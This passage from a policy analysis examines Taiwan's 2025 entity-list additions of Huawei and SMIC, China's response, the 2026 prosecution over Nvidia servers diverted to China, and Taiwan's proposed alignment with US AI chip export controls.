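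China's Foreign Ministry spoke more openly on 17 June. It objected to the listing and accused the United States of "politicizing tech and trade issues" and stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Beijing Criticizes Taiwan's Decision to Add Huawei, SMIC to Entity List* (2025). The accusation suggests that Beijing, like Lin and Liu, saw American influence behind the decision.

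The Taiwan Affairs Office replied on 25 June. Its spokeswoman, Zhu Fenglian, called Taiwan's actions "despicable" and said Taipei was trying to win favour with the United States, according to AFP's *China calls Taiwan's tech blacklist 'despicable'* (2025). She promised "effective measures" to protect normal trade across the Taiwan Strait, but the quoted remarks do not explain what these would be. Xinhua's *Mainland denounces DPP for undermining cross-Strait economic cooperation* (2025) reported her saying that technological blockades could not stop progress. (The DPP is the Democratic Progressive Party, which governs Taiwan.)

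Global Times' *Mainland slams DPP for ‘selling out’ Taiwan amid US tariffs* (2025) mentioned the chip curbs alongside a complaint that the DPP was giving away Taiwan's strategic industries under tariff pressure. This resembles Lin and Liu's argument but adds little evidence for it. Beijing has a regular interest in presenting Taiwan's government as subservient to Washington, and Zhu's quoted remarks gave no details of any bargain.

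Two weeks later, on 9 July, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to eight Taiwanese entities. Export Compliance Daily's *China Adds Taiwan Entities to Export Control List* (2025) noted that the ban came about a month after the Huawei listing. The ministry said the eight had deliberately cooperated with "Taiwan independence" forces, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry adds 8 Taiwan entities to export control list* (2025). The reported announcement did not mention Huawei or SMIC, or describe the ban as the promised retaliation.

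China's targets were mostly in defence and shipbuilding, which doesn't point to a dispute over chips either. They included the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, the Aerospace Industrial Development Corporation and the shipbuilder CSBC, as Thomson Reuters' *China adds eight Taiwan companies to export control list* (2025) shows. Retaliation may have influenced the timing, but Beijing did not tie the ban to the listing. The ban was also stricter in form than Taiwan's rule, which still allows exports to Huawei and SMIC under licence.

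Beijing could also have challenged the listing at the World Trade Organization as a trade restriction. Lin and Liu considered a case unlikely because the organisation's dispute settlement system had weakened and a formal case against Taiwan would raise awkward questions about sovereignty.

### How much business was left to lose?

Most of the Taiwanese technology companies that Taiwan's Economic Daily News approached declined to comment and said they had already distanced themselves from Huawei or stopped shipments after the US blacklisted it, according to TrendForce. The newspaper expected little effect on Taiwanese suppliers and suggested that Taiwanese makers of phones and network equipment could benefit from Huawei's difficulties.

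This is plainly right for TSMC, which no longer supplied Huawei directly. The other firms' answers deserve more caution, because they came within about a day of the ITA's confirmation, when few companies would want to disclose remaining sales to Huawei. The Shenzhen contractors had also kept working at plants linked to Huawei well after the original US blacklisting, though mostly through subsidiaries that the new listing did not cover.

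The reported answers also deal more with Huawei than with SMIC. A Taiwanese company that sold SMIC chemicals or spare parts containing no American technology could often have kept supplying it after Washington listed SMIC. If Taiwan's own listing substantially affected existing trade, it most likely did so among smaller suppliers of this kind.

The number of licence applications for sales to SMIC, and the share that the ITA refused, would measure the listing's effect much better than companies' first reactions. A fall in applications might mean that suppliers had given up on those sales, while a high approval rate would suggest that the listing mostly added paperwork. Trade statistics are less helpful because they record products and destinations but not customers. A drop in chemical exports to China could have many causes besides the listing.

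The two companies' later chips are not enough to show how much the listing affected them, either. Huawei and SMIC had already surprised American politicians in 2023 with a 7-nanometre chip made in China, three years after Huawei lost access to TSMC. Further progress might mean that Taiwanese supplies were easy to replace, that the ITA was granting licences, or that the goods were arriving through intermediaries. Slower progress could instead result from American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. In its article on the new controls, The Diplomat predicted that the listing would give China another reason to develop its own suppliers, which would make the effect of losing Taiwanese ones harder to detect.

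## AI servers diverted to China and Taiwan's 2026 move toward US rules

The June 2025 listing named particular companies, so it did little to stop AI hardware from reaching the many Chinese firms not on the list. American rules cover all of China. Since 2022 they have barred unlicensed sales of the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company that leads the AI processor market, to any customer there.

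A year after listing Huawei, Taiwan still had no offence equivalent to breaking the US rules. Its officials warned would-be sellers that they might be violating those rules, but prosecutors could charge smugglers only under other Taiwanese laws, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. Taiwan was strict about chip technology in other ways. In April 2026 a court sentenced an engineer at the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data.

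### The Super Micro case

Taiwan's first known detentions for smuggling AI chips came in May 2026. On 20 May the coast guard, working under prosecutors in the port city of Keelung, searched 12 places and seized 50 AI servers, which house such chips, made by the American company Super Micro. The next day a court ordered three men held incommunicado. They had allegedly put a false product name and destination on an export declaration, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*.

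By 24 August the case had grown, and the prosecutors indicted nine people. Some headlines said eight, because the ninth defendant faces charges only over a related diversion of money. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists the other eight:

- a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office
- two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch
- the chief executive of Albatron Technology, one of Super Micro's distributors
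- the president of Flying Tiger Technology, the company that bought the servers
- a project manager at a data centre company
- the heads of a customs clearance firm and a trading company

The person in charge of Flying Tiger was still at large, and prosecutors had not indicted him.

Nvidia and Super Micro sell these servers only to approved buyers, who must document the end user and may not resell. For orders of more than eight servers, company staff must also inspect the site. Flying Tiger ordered 130, supposedly for a rented facility in Taiwan. Prosecutors say the defendants knew that the facility lacked the electricity and bandwidth for that many servers. They also say the Nvidia manager claimed that the checks were complete when he or she asked the company to approve the order.

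Of the 130 servers, 74 reached Chinese customers, some directly and others through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers noticed irregularities in the paperwork or cargo of the remaining 56 and stopped them from leaving for Japan, Taipei Times reported. None of these accounts names the Chinese buyers. If the buyers were not on Taiwan's entity list, the Huawei listing did not apply to the sales.

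The alleged deception began well before any server reached a port, with a sale between two companies in Taiwan. Export licensing doesn't apply to domestic sales. In July the legislature's legal bureau argued that the controls should start earlier, according to Epoch Times Taiwan's *防戰略性高科技貨品繞道出口* (2026).

Prosecutors charged the eight with breach of trust and forgery. Both charges concern the deception, including the alleged betrayal of Nvidia and Super Micro by their own staff, rather than the arrival of the chips in China. Someone who already owned such servers and sold them openly to an unlisted Chinese company, with truthful papers, would probably have committed neither offence.

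The export rules carried a much weaker penalty. Prosecutors say the man still at large received more than US$21.2 million from the sale of the 74 servers. The highest administrative fine for a single unlicensed export is NT$3 million, less than 0.5 percent of that amount.

Reports differ on the sentences. Prosecutors want the five-year maximum for four of the nine defendants, including the Nvidia manager, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* gives a figure of up to six years and lists "illegal exports" among the charges. That description of the charges is probably imprecise, and the higher figure may reflect the securities charges that three defendants face over about NT$39 million of Albatron's assets.

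Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators led to the arrests of two former employees. There appears to have been no verdict by early December 2026.

In another case, New Taipei prosecutors indicted ten people in October for allegedly reselling military-grade chips from two American companies to Hong Kong for delivery to China, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026).

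In a separate American case, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges of conspiring to divert US-assembled servers to China in violation of US export control laws. American prosecutors could therefore charge the diversion itself, which Taiwanese prosecutors could not do.

### The promise to Washington

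Taiwan and the United States signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) in February 2026, with a commitment to cooperate more closely on export controls, according to 創新聞's *黃仁勳遭美國國會盯上* (2026). In return for investment and other concessions, Washington cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. By early December, most of the resulting changes to Taiwan's controls were still plans:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
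|---|---|
| Export-control commitments in the ART | Signed; unclear whether the legislature has approved the agreement |
| Controls on AI servers and advanced chips for all customers in China | Proposed, with no start date |
| Up to five years in prison for exporting that hardware to China without a licence | Proposed; already in force for twelve types of chipmaking equipment |
| A new Article 13-2 of the Foreign Trade Act, with heavier penalties | Proposed by legislators |
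| Alignment with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) | Planned by the MOEA |

As officials describe them, the ART's terms on export controls are fairly general. At a legislative hearing on 2 November, the head of the ITA said the aim was to keep advanced semiconductors and related equipment from reaching countries of concern. The MOEA planned additional regulatory measures, rules consistent with American ones and an effective enforcement system, according to PTS News' *立院公聽會討論修貿易法* (2026).

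Legislative approval of the ART may matter less for these controls than for the rest of the agreement. The MOEA cites both the ART and the Foreign Trade Act as its authority, and it can tighten controls under the Act by announcement.

### From a chip threshold to prison terms

Bloomberg first described the main proposal in June 2026, citing people familiar with the talks. Under it, Taiwan would restrict sales of AI chips above a certain processing power to all customers in China, much as the United States does. Senior officials on both sides still had to approve a deal, and Taiwan's government had not decided how much of the American policy to adopt.

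The MOEA confirmed only part of this. It said the two governments were discussing "the inclusion of advanced chips under regulatory control", according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). A week later Kung, the economics minister, told legislators that amendments were under way but needed agreement between ministries.

Kung was more definite in October, when he confirmed to Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, which would make it a crime under the Foreign Trade Act to send restricted AI hardware to China. He gave no date, according to Liberty Times' *台灣出手了* (2026). Kung also linked the plan to the ART, saying "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

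The five-year term in that headline is the Act's existing maximum. The MOEA could presumably apply it to AI servers and chips by adding them to the twelve types of chipmaking equipment already restricted for China, without asking the legislature to amend the Act.

Some legislators still wanted to rewrite the law. Their proposed Article 13-2 would cover equipment, certain integrated circuits, and key materials and parts for chipmaking. They also proposed longer sentences, higher fines, mandatory confiscation of illegal profits and a rule against evasion through third countries.

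The experts at the November hearing disagreed about whether this was necessary. Wang Guo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, said chip supply chains were changing so quickly that Taiwan needed a law that let it respond more urgently to world events. Ching-Fu Lin, who co-wrote The Diplomat's analysis of the Huawei listing, thought the ministry could achieve the same thing by announcing a separate list of high-tech goods for China.

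Lin's approach looks better for keeping up with new chips because the ministry can revise an announcement much faster than legislators can amend a statute. Heavier sentences would still need a vote.

The plan to match the FDPR, which Chuang reported in early November, is the hardest to assess. It could mean only that Taiwan would require its own licences for the chips and servers that the American rule covers, which would fit Kung's remarks. A fuller version would also cover goods that foreign factories make with Taiwanese technology, and would probably need new legislation.

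By December, officials sounded more cautious and were vaguer than Kung had been in October. On 6 December the MOEA said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. The ministry did not explain what the expansion would involve or answer questions from AFP.

The MOEA issued the statement in response to reports that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese suppliers, including Compal and Asus, to pause shipments, according to the financial news site cnyes (2026). Two days earlier, Nvidia had said it was re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules. The MOEA added that several suspected transshipment cases had reached the judicial authorities and that it had held 18 sessions during the year to remind companies of the rules.

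### The lists after June 2025

While these plans were under discussion, the ITA kept adding names to Taiwan's entity list. According to TechNews, it published the next major update on the evening of 9 June 2026, as the ministry responded to reports of the proposed chip controls. The update, which is in force, added 145 names by Global Trade Alert's count, compared with 601 the previous June.

It is unclear whether the ministry adopted all 18 items it proposed for the list of controlled goods in November 2025, which included quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. The 60-day preview of the proposal should have ended in January 2026. Even if the ministry did adopt them all, an item on the general control list does not automatically join the China list, which carries prison terms. In November 2026, PTS News still described the China list as covering only twelve types of equipment.

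A study published on 28 August 2026 gives a better idea of how closely Taiwan follows US designations. Wang Tsai-yi, a non-resident fellow at the Taiwanese think tank DSET (the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology), compared Taiwan's entity list with the US Entity List. For each period, Wang calculated what share of the parties Washington listed also appeared on Taiwan's list.

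The two lists had 1,490 entities in common at the end of 2025, Focus Taiwan reported. Taiwan had added 55.36% of the entities that the United States listed between 2018 and 2025, and 79.7% of those listed between 2023 and 2025. The American and Japanese lists overlapped by only about 7% under the same method. Wang linked the change, which began in 2022, to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Taiwan's growing importance in supply chains.

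Focus Taiwan does not report how many entities are missing from Taiwan's list, but other figures allow an estimate. Both governments had added the same 1,204 entities since 2018. If those are the 55.36% of US additions that Taiwan also listed, Washington added about 2,175 and Taiwan left out roughly 970. The estimate excludes entities the United States listed before 2018.

Wang's example of a missing company was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chipmaker that Washington listed in 2018. Reports suggested that it could serve as an "underground fab", or hidden chip plant, for Huawei. A Taiwanese company that sells to Fujian Jinhua does not break the end-user rules, so the government cannot use them to stop the sale. Controls on particular goods could still apply, as could Huawei's own listing if officials could prove that Huawei was the real user.

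Wang recommended that the ITA compare the two lists, focusing on US designations from before 2022, and choose the entities that matter most to Taiwan's economic security. The ITA could do this without new legislation, as it had in June 2025 when it added Huawei and SMIC, which were also older US designations.

The percentages count names rather than trade, so one large customer missing from Taiwan's list could matter more than hundreds of small companies on it. But they show that Taiwan was already copying most new American designations before it signed the ART. The larger remaining difference was in how Taiwan treated AI hardware sold to unlisted customers in China.

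### How far to follow Washington

Closer alignment would give Taiwanese prosecutors a charge that fits the conduct they are trying to stop, and might also protect Taiwan from American penalties. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that the Commerce Department would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of its new rule. Possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign people and companies involved in evasion could be added to the US Entity List.

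The warning does not name Taiwan, and Taiwan is not among the five countries for which the rule newly requires licences because of diversion risk: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and new American import restrictions could undo some of its gains from the ART's lower tariffs.

The American rule was already affecting Taiwanese server makers. Gigabyte had paused some server orders for Southeast Asia while it waited for export licences, according to SunMedia's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026). The region accounts for 20% to 25% of its server business, though the company said overall demand had not weakened. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron were assessing the effect on their supply chains and delivery times.

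These costs are a poor guide to what Taiwan's own proposal would cost. A law-abiding exporter already needs American permission to sell Nvidia servers to China, so a Taiwanese control would mostly add a second application and the risk of prison for staff who ignored it. Investors still seemed worried. In early trading after Bloomberg reported the proposal in June, shares in Gigabyte fell by as much as 3.2% and shares in Asus by as much as 4.4%, more than the broader market.

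Autonomy is a more serious concern, because American policy changes. In April 2025 Washington required licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but later that year it allowed some sales to resume. If Taiwan wrote a fixed threshold into its criminal law, a sale that Washington had approved could still be illegal in Taiwan. If Taiwan instead adopted every American revision, Washington would in practice decide which exports could send a Taiwanese manager to prison. A list that the MOEA could revise quickly, with licences for approved sales, would reduce both problems.

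Taiwan's leaders have also been uneasy about using chips as a political weapon. In 2025 the government restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, but reversed the decision two days later. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponise semiconductors but would respond if others harmed its interests.

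China could retaliate against controls on AI hardware, as it threatened to do over the Huawei listing. SunMedia reported that chips and parts for information and communications products make up more than 80% of Taiwan's exports to China, so the industry most affected by the controls also has the most trade to lose. The headline of a June TechNews commentary claimed that possible Chinese economic coercion no longer influenced the government's decisions on chip controls. That claim is hard to accept entirely after six months without a final rule, though talks with Washington or between ministries could also have caused the delay.

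In April 2026, China introduced rules against foreign sanctions and the reach of foreign laws. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution warned that if these conflicted with Taiwan's rules, Taiwanese engineers based in Shanghai and other Chinese cities could face a greater risk of legal action or exit bans.
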